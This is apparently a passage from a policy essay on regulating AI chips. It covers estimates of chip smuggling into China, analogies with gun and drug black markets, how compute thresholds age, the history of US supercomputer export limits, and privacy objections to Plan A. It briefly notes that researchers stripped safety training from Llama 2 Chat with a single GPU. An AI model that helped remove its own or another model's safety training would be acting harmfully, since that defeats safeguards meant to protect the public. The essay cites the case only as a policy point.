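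Nvidia already weakens its gaming cards in some ways. It dropped the fast direct link between cards from its gaming line after the RTX 3090, released in 2020. The RTX 5090 also does 8-bit arithmetic at half speed when it sums the results at higher precision, a penalty that Nvidia has generally not imposed on professional cards built from the same chips. Nvidia probably imposes these limits to make businesses buy the expensive models. So manufacturers know how to weaken a consumer card selectively and have a commercial reason to do it. But halving one rate is far less than a tenfold cut in training speed, and nobody has shown that a card can lose that much and still run games as well as before.

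The reply also works only against large training runs. Slow connections would not have hindered the researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat with a single GPU. Running a finished model takes less precision and memory than training it, so a card that can still run the AI in a game can probably still run a harmful model of modest size. Better algorithms would also weaken the protection. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, they would cancel a tenfold loss in about two years.

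A regulator would do better to set a test than to prescribe a design. A laboratory could measure how fast a new card trains a standard AI model and how fast it draws a standard scene, and the regulator could approve the card for open sale if its training speed was low enough relative to its drawing speed. Few companies design graphics chips, so testing each new card would be manageable, as it was for CB radios. The test would need frequent updating, since manufacturers would design to it and programmers would look for training methods that it didn't measure.

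Some owners object in principle to a computer designed to perform badly at a task they might choose. The student's objection would be more practical, because eight redesigned cards would still render her films but would take 20 months to finish a two-month training run. She could rent computing power, or the government could let her apply for an unaltered card, much as Europeans can apply for a stronger bleach. The government would get far more than five applications a year, because training small models is an ordinary part of studying computer science.

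## Black markets in chips, guns and drugs

Someone who can't get a controlled product lawfully can buy it from a person who acquired it legally (diversion), steal it, import it from a place without the rule, or make it at home. American criminals probably get most of their guns through diversion, American methamphetamine users depend on imports, and Chinese buyers of restricted AI chips depend almost entirely on diversion.

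| Source | Guns used in US crime | Methamphetamine used in the US | Restricted AI chips in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion from lawful sale | Probably the largest source | Cold medicine for small labs, now a minor share | Nearly all known cases |
| Theft | Large; owners reported about a million guns stolen from 2017 to 2021 | Negligible | No large case known |
| Import from a place without the rule | Small | Dominant | Chips cross borders, but only after a lawful sale elsewhere |
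| Home manufacture | About 4 percent of traced guns in 2021 | Once important, now minor | None |

The entries for guns are the least certain. In the 2016 survey of American prisoners, only about 6 percent of those who had carried a gun said they had stolen it, but others may have bought stolen guns on the street without knowing it. The source of illegal guns also depends on the country. Mexico has strict gun laws and a neighbor with looser ones, and about 70 percent of the guns that Mexican authorities recovered and submitted for tracing from 2014 to 2018 had come from the United States.

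Smuggled AI chips cross a border too, but unlike methamphetamine they start as the legal product of a known company. All 12 cases of chips leaving lawful channels in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) are diversions rather than thefts. According to the study, reselling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers there can advertise openly, unlike drug dealers in the United States.

Some of the chips may first change hands in the United States, where no license is needed. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. These deals aren't necessarily illegal, and the chips may not have gone on to China. But buyers in the United States can pass chips on to firms abroad, and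 a register of exports alone would not record the original domestic purchase.

### Guns made at home

Federal law requires companies that make or sell firearms to hold a license, mark each gun with a serial number and run a background check on the buyer. In the 2010s, several companies began selling kits of pistol parts with an unfinished frame. They argued that a box of parts was not a firearm, so they sold the kits without serial numbers or background checks.

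The federal firearms bureau, ATF, issued a rule in 2022 that treated many of these kits as firearms. The Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. The law covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a shot, and Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion described a person who turned a kit they had never seen before into a working pistol in 21 minutes. The court decided only that the law covers some kits, and left open how unfinished a part must be before it stops counting as part of a gun.

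The ruling applies to companies that sell kits. Federal law still lets anyone who may own guns make one for personal use, from raw materials or with a 3D printer, without giving it a serial number, though some states require one. Police asked ATF to trace about 1,600 homemade guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, though some of that increase probably came from officers learning to recognize and report such guns. The traces almost never led to an owner.

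Nobody can make an advanced AI chip this way. A leading-edge factory costs around $20 billion and needs machines that only ASML makes. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that even Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei's 2026 output will be only 1 to 2 percent of American production, which includes chips from Nvidia and other companies. If a company backed by a large state is this far behind, a criminal group has no prospect of making such chips in secret.

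The closest equivalent to a homemade chip is one that a legitimate factory makes for a customer who hides the real buyer. By one estimate, Huawei obtained more than two million processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside finished chips, from TSMC through another company before TSMC stopped supplying that company in 2024. A chip law would therefore have to cover unfinished dies, just as the gun rule covers unfinished frames. Dies would be easier to police, because officials would only have to watch a few factories, while anyone with a workshop can finish a pistol frame.

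### Estimates of chip smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two methods. One starts with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents left lawful channels or went missing. Epoch AI lowers that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters far more. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the true total would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, 520,000 at 25 percent, and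 about 160,000 at 80 percent. Epoch AI treats all of these rates as possible. Its central guess of about 25 percent draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be much like chip smuggling.

The other method starts from the market inside China and multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,500 chips each would account for about 112,000 chips a year. Reporters have found between 70 and 100 dealers, but how many chips each one sells is very uncertain. Epoch AI uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 per dealer in a normal year. The court-based method gives a central estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the dealer-based method gives 700,000. Their rough agreement is reassuring, although the methods aren't fully independent, since a few of the same cases appear in both.

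| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are related because ChinaTalk started from the figure by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the think tank's model. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. That range covers all three central figures, but it is so wide that a regulator planning around it could hardly tell whether smuggling was a minor problem or a second supply chain.

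Online advertisements are weaker evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Where sellers stated their stock, listings for whole servers averaged about 1,200 processors and listings for separate cards about 400. Taken at face value, the listings implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they don't have yet, and more than one dealer can advertise the same chips.

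Customs records can point to smuggling even when nobody is caught or advertises honestly. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy around 180,000 H100-equivalents at about $17,700 each, the average price in the largest American smuggling case. But two countries' trade records often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and not every server contains restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined trade and company data with Chinese government records. It identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchases by universities, and says its findings understate the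 volume.

Smuggling is clearly growing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the gray market is outgrowing the system meant to contain it. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing power rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. But lawful supply grew almost as fast. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and that companies installed 2.7 times as much new capacity as in 2024. Smugglers took between 3 and 4 percent of new capacity in both years. On these numbers, enforcement was about as effective in 2025 as in 2024, though the estimates are uncertain enough that it could have improved or worsened.

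### The prosecutions

Epoch AI's table lists three of the cases that American prosecutors announced in 2025, involving about 400 older A100 chips in Tampa, 1,600 chips in Los Angeles and 1,776 H100s in Houston. According to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology. Epoch AI converts that sum to roughly 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents.

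One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in the five American cases it reviewed. Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 advanced servers entered China. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California company owner over another $300 million of equipment.

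The Super Micro indictment doubled the total alleged in Epoch AI's table, which would otherwise have been about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to 282,000. The total rose because a case became public, while the amount of smuggling stayed the same. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases together account for nearly nine-tenths of the table, but the figure for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is much less certain. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, but Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none are.

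Even the indictment gives no exact total for the servers that reached China. It alleges that servers worth $510 million arrived there in April and May 2025, and that most of the servers the buyer ordered over the whole scheme went there. Prosecutors also allege that a compliance count in August 2025 recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's site when the real ones had already gone to China. This suggests that the reliability of the audits the Chip Security Act would accept depends on the auditor's independence.

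A single court case against a chip smuggler can expose a long series of earlier sales, because smugglers leave invoices, serial numbers and bank transfers. Investigators learn little about last year's shipments from a seized shipment of methamphetamine, so Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than researchers would use for drugs. But the number of prosecutions can also rise because officials are trying harder, as Czech arrests for methamphetamine did.

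Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that the company had broken no trade laws. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a Fortune commentary, claims that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have nonetheless reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Both statements could be true, because a manufacturer can obey the law at the first sale and still supply a black market through its customers' resales, as gun makers do. At the price per H100-equivalent in the Super Micro case, $10 billion would buy about 560,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's central estimate, but the commentary doesn't explain where its figure comes from.

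### Street prices

Smuggled chips resell for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. In one reported case, hardware worth about $50 million at list price sold for $103 million, and in another, hardware worth $180 million sold for $230 million. Cold medicine had a much larger markup, reselling for at least four times the pharmacy price.

A Chinese laboratory that pays the usual markup of 50 to 100 percent gets between half and two-thirds as many chips for its money as a lawful buyer. The controls therefore work somewhat like a tax. That is a real handicap for a company buying thousands of chips, but it suggests that anyone with enough money can find a seller. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a repost of a Financial Times investigation, quotes a distributor who said "It's like a seafood market" when speaking to the newspaper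 in 2025.

Prices don't directly measure volume, however. A modest markup could mean that smugglers bring in plenty of chips, or that buyers won't pay much extra because they can rent similar chips abroad. The reported prices also come from dealers who were willing to talk to journalists, and from deals large or careless enough to attract attention.

### Gaming cards on the black market

The dealers also sell consumer hardware. The Financial Times investigation found RTX 5090 cards advertised openly on Chinese social media alongside H100s and H200s. After the United States restricted exports of the RTX 4090 in late 2023, hardware news sites reported that workshops in China were rebuilding the cards with coolers suited to servers, and later with twice the memory, to sell them for AI work.

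Price helps explain the demand for RTX 5090s. At 2025 prices, 15 of them cost as much as one H100 and together have more than six times its rated speed. The connections between the cards are slow, but a company that wants to run finished models or train small ones can tolerate that.

Reports like these show that the trade exists, but not how large it is. The cases in Epoch AI's table involve data-center chips, and its count of Nvidia's sales excludes gaming cards, so a large trade in gaming cards would barely affect either figure. If the student sold her eight cards online and the buyer took them to Shanghai, China's supply would grow by 3.4 H100-equivalents. Her sale to a stranger in her own country would be legal, and probably nobody would ever count it.

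### If 1, 5 or 10 percent leaked

A leakage rate is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the stock. In April 2026, Epoch AI described 1 million H100-equivalents as about 5 percent of all the AI computing power sold so far, which puts the total at roughly 20 million. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. According to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, that was 65.5 percent of the major designers' total, which was therefore about 4.5 million. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions are growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the world's stock would have reached about 50 million H100-equivalents by early December 2026. This extrapolation ignores chips that owners have retired.

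For comparison, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from July 2026. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) still describes it as the largest in the world in November.

| Share leaked | H100-equivalents | Compared with Colossus 2 | Time to repeat GPT-4's training if all worked together |
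|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 500,000 | Just under half | 19 hours |
| 5 percent | 2.5 million | 2.3 times | Under 4 hours |
| 10 percent | 5 million | 4.5 times | About 2 hours |

The last column assumes that the chips run at 30 percent of their rated speed and that someone could connect millions of them, which nobody has done. The middle row is the more useful comparison. A leak of 5 percent would exceed the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in 2025.

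Black-market chips go to many separate buyers, though. One Chinese dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. At the same 30 percent, a buyer with 300 H100s would need about three and a half years to repeat GPT-4's training, while a buyer with 2,000 would need six or seven months. If 2.5 million H100-equivalents leaked to 10,000 unconnected buyers with 250 each, none of them could train a frontier model in a reasonable time, so a leak of 1 percent to a single buyer would be more dangerous.

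A single leaked pistol can kill someone the same night, and a thousand guns spread among a thousand people are at least as dangerous as a thousand in one warehouse. American civilians own roughly 400 million guns, so a leak of 1 percent would be 4 million, or about 190 for every gun homicide in 2021. Enforcement that prevents one gun diversion in ten probably prevents some killings. With chips meant for frontier training, preventing a thousand small sales might achieve nothing if one large buyer still got through. Stopping that buyer might be enough, even if the small sales continued.

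How much leakage a government can accept therefore depends on what it is trying to prevent. American export controls aim to limit China's total computing power, so every smuggled chip counts about equally, whether it trains a model or answers customers' questions. Losing 3 percent of the world's supply to smuggling undermines that aim because it makes up a third of China's supply. The draft treaty needs much tighter control, because 300 H100s, or one in every 170,000 of the world's H100-equivalents, could pass its absolute limit of 10^24 operations in a little over two months. Some harms, such as stripping the safety training from a published model, take only one chip, just as a shooting takes only one gun, and no realistic leakage rate would be low enough to prevent them.

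## Small purchases that add up and thresholds that age

A thousand chips in a thousand homes can't train a frontier model unless someone connects them. A rule with a size threshold therefore has to cover owners who combine holdings that each fall below it. It also has to account for faster hardware, because a gaming computer may one day reach a speed that only a data center reaches now. Small purchases of cold medicine can also be combined, but a threshold set in grams doesn't age in the same way because a gram of the medicine stays the same from year to year.

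### Chips multiplied by days

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would leave owners of up to 16 H100-equivalents alone, partly because of how long that many chips would take to reach its limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips do 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent of their rated speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. An H100 is rated at 1.979 × 10^15 such operations a second, so 16 of them perform

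16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second.

At that rate they take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, above which the treaty would require approval, and two years to reach 10^24, above which it would ban training. The table applies the same assumptions to other hardware.

| Hardware | 10^22 operations | 10^23 operations | 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
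| The student's eight RTX 5090s | 35 days | 11 months | 9.5 years |
| 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

An owner can make up for having fewer chips by waiting longer. One H100 can do as much in 117 days as 16 can in a week. A cap on chips therefore limits only how fast an owner can work, whereas a cap on cold medicine limits how much methamphetamine a buyer can make. The chip cap is still a strong barrier at the upper limit, where the wait would be 32 years, because no chip stays useful that long.

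The barrier is weaker for models that already exist. The draft treaty would ban further training of these models above 10^23 operations, because people already have copies of many powerful ones. Sixteen undeclared chips could reach that limit in 73 days. Scher and colleagues accept that the chip threshold might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, which would double the time to 146 days.

Suppose 100 laboratories own 15 H100s each, so none has to declare anything. If they could pool their chips without losing efficiency, the 1,500 chips would reach 10^24 operations in about eight days. The draft treaty covers this case by treating chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if their owners network them to work together. The laboratories would therefore break the rule as soon as they pooled their chips.

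The harder part is noticing when small purchases add up. People who split up their purchases of cold medicine to stay under the legal limit, known as smurfing, have to bring the boxes to whoever is making the drug, and police can follow them. Laboratories that split up their chip purchases could leave every chip where it was, so there would be no deliveries to follow.

The treaty would have governments make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, so that they catch new clusters early. Three RTX 5090s exceed that threshold. Scher and colleagues say in their notes that there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips, and that a cluster's total capacity is what matters. On that reading, the student's purchase would interest the authorities even though she would not have to declare it.

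### Scattered devices and stockpiled cards

Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, or 400 to 800 million devices if eight billion are in use. This estimate is the main published argument that consumer devices are safe to ignore.

According to Astral Codex Ten, it is barely possible to imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many devices, and impossible to imagine it doing so in secret. Somebody would have to install software on hundreds of millions of machines and keep it running for months. Owners would notice hot phones and drained batteries, and security researchers would analyze the software.

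This argument is convincing for devices that stay with their owners. It applies less to someone who buys only the fastest gaming cards and puts them in one building. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, simulates that case and estimates that a well-funded Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, over ten years. That would be enough to repeat GPT-4's training quickly but not to keep up with the frontier. Better enforcement could cut the number of cards by about two-thirds.

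The number of gaming cards a buyer would need depends on the model they want to train. IAPS estimates that data-center chips train large models about three times as fast as consumer cards. If a gaming card does a third of the work of an H100 running at 30 percent utilization, roughly 6,400 cards could repeat GPT-4's training in six months. They would cost $13 million at the RTX 5090's launch price, before servers and electricity, and draw less than four megawatts. The purchase would be hard to notice in the sales figures for gaming cards.

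Nobody is known to have done this, and the engineering would be hard. But GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, so Plan A's estimate is reassuring about today's frontier models and much less so about those of a few years ago. Aarne and Petrie are less worried about stockpiling. They doubt that enough gaming cards exist for a very large effort, and note that a buyer becomes more conspicuous as his share of the market grows. These arguments also apply mainly to models near the frontier.

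*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) explains that training over scattered hardware is also improving, because newer methods need less communication between sites.

### How a fixed number ages

As chips get faster and cheaper, ordinary owners reach a fixed threshold. Eight of the best gaming cards now total 3.4 H100-equivalents. If the fastest card doubles in speed every two and a half years, eight would pass 16 H100-equivalents in less than six years, and a single card would in about 13. If computing keeps getting 30 percent cheaper each year, the price of 16 H100-equivalents will fall from $500,000 in 2025 to about $84,000 after five years and $14,000 after ten, as much as many hobbyists spend on a car.

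Data-center hardware also ends up in homes once it is old and cheap. A reader of Astral Codex Ten described building a home computer from used server parts in 2016 and objected to any fixed limit that such machines would eventually exceed.

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model with a given ability. If that amount fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years. Training it on 16 H100s would then take nine days instead of two years.

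A fixed threshold can become too strict and too lax at the same time. As chips get faster, it covers more people who pose no more danger than before, while better algorithms let people below it do more harm. Raising the threshold helps with the first problem but makes the second worse.

### American limits on computer exports

The United States has tried before to keep an export threshold for computer speed up to date. In the 1990s and early 2000s, it rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required licenses to export fast ones to certain countries. Officials worried that foreign governments would use them to design nuclear weapons, break codes and run military operations.

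In September 1993 the Clinton administration redefined a supercomputer as a machine that could run at 2,000 MTOPS or more, according to *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (HPC Select News, 1993). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report to Congress, states that most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS by 2004. The government had to keep raising the limit to avoid requiring export licenses for ordinary office computers.

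| Date | Limit above which exports needed a license | Destinations |
|---|---|---|
| September 1993 | 194 MTOPS, up from 12.5 | General limit |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, less for military ones | China, Russia and others |
| July 1999 | 20,000 MTOPS, up from 10,000 | Much of Asia, most of South America |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | China, Russia and others |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | China, Russia and others |
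| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | China, Russia and others |

When officials announced the 1999 increase, they promised to review it within six months, according to the Arms Control Association. That schedule was still too slow for Apple, which launched the Power Mac G4 that year. Even the slowest model was too fast to export freely to about 50 countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*.

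The government never classified Apple's computer as a weapon, according to TechJunkie, although Apple ran an advertisement boasting that it had. The government had already decided to raise the export limit, but the change didn't take effect until January 2000, according to Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*. When Nvidia's RTX 4090 exceeded a similar limit in 2023, the government kept that limit in place.

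Raising the limit also caused problems. After the 1996 change, companies exported computers to China and Russia without licenses, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, according to GAO (1998). A companion report, GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), found that the government had worked out what computer speeds other countries needed for nuclear weapons, but not for other military uses. By 2000, members of Congress were asking GAO whether the licensing process still protected national security.

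A 1998 law required the president to justify each increase in the limit. He had to show that foreign companies sold computers between the old limit and the new one, list the military uses of such computers, and assess the effect on national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the president had not adequately justified the January 2001 increase.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) criticized the next revision more harshly. The president's report had predicted that computers near 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies the report named and found that only one was making such a machine. The prediction had come from industry representatives, and the revision had begun with a letter from an industry group. GAO counted seven revisions since 1993, which together had raised the limit nearly a thousandfold.

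The president had also acted without the agreement of the other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum that coordinates such controls. They later agreed to the same threshold. In December 2003 the United States adopted the forum's revised list, which raised the general control level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

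The measure, MTOPS, became outdated along with the limit. It described a computer's theoretical performance, and officials and companies told GAO that it no longer reflected how modern machines performed. The government replaced it with Weighted TeraFLOPS in 2006. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's justification still didn't fully meet the 1998 law's requirements.

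Officials also disagreed about whether linked computers could replace a single powerful one. The State Department argued in 2002 that the controls could no longer work because a country could link weaker computers together. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single powerful machine. McLoughlin and Fergusson suggest that the answer depends on the task. Some battlefield software needed one large computer to take in data from many sources at once, while other parts of the work ran well on a cluster. Frontier AI training now always uses clusters, so the State Department's argument is stronger today. However, the fast connections inside those clusters are specialized products that a government can also control.

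The old limits may have been useless by 2002, but the government kept raising them without first finding out what anyone could do with the extra speed, and it relied on the companies that wanted to sell the faster machines.

### How far gaming cards lag behind

An RTX 5090's rated 8-bit speed is 42 percent of an H100's but only about 18 percent of that of Google's newer TPUv7. Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025 that the leading gaming cards were "not dramatically less powerful" for AI than the leading data-center chips. IAPS forecast that the gap in training speed would grow from threefold in 2025 to about fivefold in 2035. It based this on data-center chips improving faster and on manufacturers wanting businesses to keep buying the expensive products.

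IAPS finds that the best gaming cards still offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as data-center chips. It also warns that the trend could reverse, because if gaming cards became the only AI hardware that American companies could sell in China, those companies would have a reason to make them better at AI.

A growing performance gap between AI accelerators and gaming cards makes it easier to write a rule that covers the accelerators and exempts the cards. But gaming cards are getting faster too, so they can still cross a fixed threshold.

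### Thresholds that stay put

The FAA has used 250 grams as the threshold for registering hobbyists' drones since 2015 and has had little reason to change it, because a drone of that weight hurts about as much when it falls on someone as it did then. Drones below the threshold now carry better cameras, so it protects privacy somewhat less than it used to, but the FAA did not choose it for that purpose.

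Pseudoephedrine is an even clearer case. Drug producers have found simpler methods since Congress capped daily purchases at 3.6 grams, but chemistry limits how much methamphetamine anyone can make from a gram. Training a model with a given ability may similarly require a minimum amount of computation. If so, nobody knows what that minimum is, and researchers keep finding ways to use less.

### Raising the threshold

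A legislature could tie the threshold to consumer hardware, so that ordinary owners never reach it. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is about 38 times as fast as the fastest gaming card. If the treaty kept that ratio and gaming cards doubled in speed every two and a half years, the threshold would be 256 H100-equivalents after ten years. An owner just below it could then perform 10^24 operations in about 46 days, instead of the two years it would take just below the original threshold.

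Limits on the size of training runs face similar pressure. Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use them, as the EU does, must either cope with a large number of models or raise the limit over time.

Aarne and Petrie make the best case for a rising threshold. They argue that better algorithms help large developers as well as small ones, so whoever has the most computing power should stay ahead and can use that lead to build defenses. Regulators would then need to watch only the most advanced models of the day.

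That is plausible for a danger like hacking, where defenders with better models can fix flaws before attackers find them. It is much less reassuring if a model of a certain ability could cause a catastrophe no matter what models others had, as Scher and colleagues fear. Any increase should at least come after the analysis that the 1998 law called for, showing what people could do with hardware between the old and new thresholds.

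### Lowering the threshold

A regulator who wanted to keep a fixed ability out of reach would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds each year, a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. Two of today's best gaming cards together exceed 0.6. After four years the threshold would be 0.2, and a single card would require a declaration.

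Inspectors would then face all the difficulties of a registry for gaming cards. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on algorithms to slow their improvement, which would somewhat limit scientific freedom. Their draft also lets the head of the treaty's technical body change the cluster threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Apple might have welcomed such a quick change in 1999, but a laboratory that had just bought its chips might object to one.

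### Counting clusters

A rule can also apply to clusters instead of individual chips. Shavit (2023) proposed an early version, in which governments would monitor large quantities of specialized chips and leave consumer devices alone. The draft treaty's threshold works this way. O'Gara and colleagues describe how hardware could help enforce such a rule by verifying how a cluster is set up and limiting how many accelerators an owner can connect.

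For proposals aimed at frontier training, this is the best of the three options because it puts duties on the people who combine chips. But inspectors would have to check networks as well as sales. A chip has a serial number and a first buyer, but an owner can create or break up a cluster by changing the wiring.

The numbers that define a cluster can also become outdated. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits a second because it was faster than internet connections outside data centers, but the Swiss provider Init7 already sells 25-gigabit lines to homes. A single card could also exceed the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents one day. A rule could require a minimum number of chips as well as a minimum capacity, though manufacturers might respond by making larger chips.

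Regular reviews could keep a cluster threshold useful for longer, but not indefinitely. Plan A is designed to work within that limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* expects the United States and China to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and estimates that a government using the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It also expects that dangerous training may eventually need only the sort of hardware a university owns, at which point neither country could trust the other's chip count. The plan therefore aims to solve the main safety problems by about 2040, while the count is still reliable.

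## The argument by analogy, premise by premise

Critics of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint American and Chinese limit on AI, say its chip rules would create a surveillance state. In July 2026 Scott Alexander replied that the United States already has similar rules for controlled medicines such as the anti-anxiety drug Xanax, and that most people barely notice them. He deals with those rules as a psychiatrist, and he also worked on Plan A.

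### Chips as controlled medicines

Pharmacies that sell Xanax must register, pass inspections and show that their stocks are secure, according to Astral Codex Ten. They also record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Under Plan A, chip factories would play the role of the drug factories, and companies such as Google would play the role of the pharmacies.

Alexander considers two drawbacks of regulation. Rules can burden the product itself, and he concedes that the medicine rules are a nuisance and sometimes contribute to severe shortages. Enforcement can also harm everyone else, as when the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and drug-sniffing dogs at airports.

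Alexander concedes that Plan A has three substantial drawbacks: much heavier regulation of the chip industry, a temporary tax on consumer hardware if production grows enough, and a ban on training new open-weight models. To offset the ban, the plan would require AI companies to publish their research so that rivals can catch up. He admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without the publishing rule.

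The argument depends on five premises:

- Medicine controls have not led to general surveillance.
- Chips are easier to control than medicines because fewer companies make them.
- The rules would leave ordinary owners alone.
- Controlling who has chips controls what people do with them.
- The rules can succeed even if some people evade them.

### Surveillance

The war on drugs is the obvious objection to the premise about surveillance. Alexander answers that the rules for Xanax, which is still sold legally, mostly affect Xanax factories. Companies that want to keep their registration usually comply without being raided, and the same should be true of Nvidia and Google.

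The prescription databases are harder to dismiss. Oregon made its database for doctors and required police to get a court order before they could see the records. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the DEA could demand the records with an administrative subpoena, which needs no judge's approval in advance. A register of companies that own data centers would contain far less about anyone's private life, but Plan A goes beyond a register.

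*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario that presents Plan A, objects to the taps the plan would put on data centers' optical cables. The taps would let a government read what people ask an AI and what it answers. Plan A's supporters expect most of the economy to run on AI, so the taps would expose business plans, political strategy and private worries.

The plan offers "zero data retention", meaning that AI companies would not store what consumers type. According to the critique, however, it limits full protection to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run under a weaker, probabilistic version, and 100 billion under none, so only about 0.1 percent of the total would have any protection. The plan also has no way to make either government honor the guarantee, although it has elaborate measures to stop them from leaving the deal.

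The percentage understates the protection, since 100 million H100-equivalents is about twice the world's current stock. The point about enforcement is stronger. A Plan A co-author replied under the critique that the plan would still work with much more zero-retention computing and without the ban on open weights. The co-author also argued that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would control advanced AI.

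Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to giving governments this much power. He argues that states have caused more of history's horrors than companies, and that network taps and the ability to shut down 90 percent of training hardware are tools for repression. In his view, the plan's checks would detect a country that cheated on the deal but not a government that abused its own citizens.

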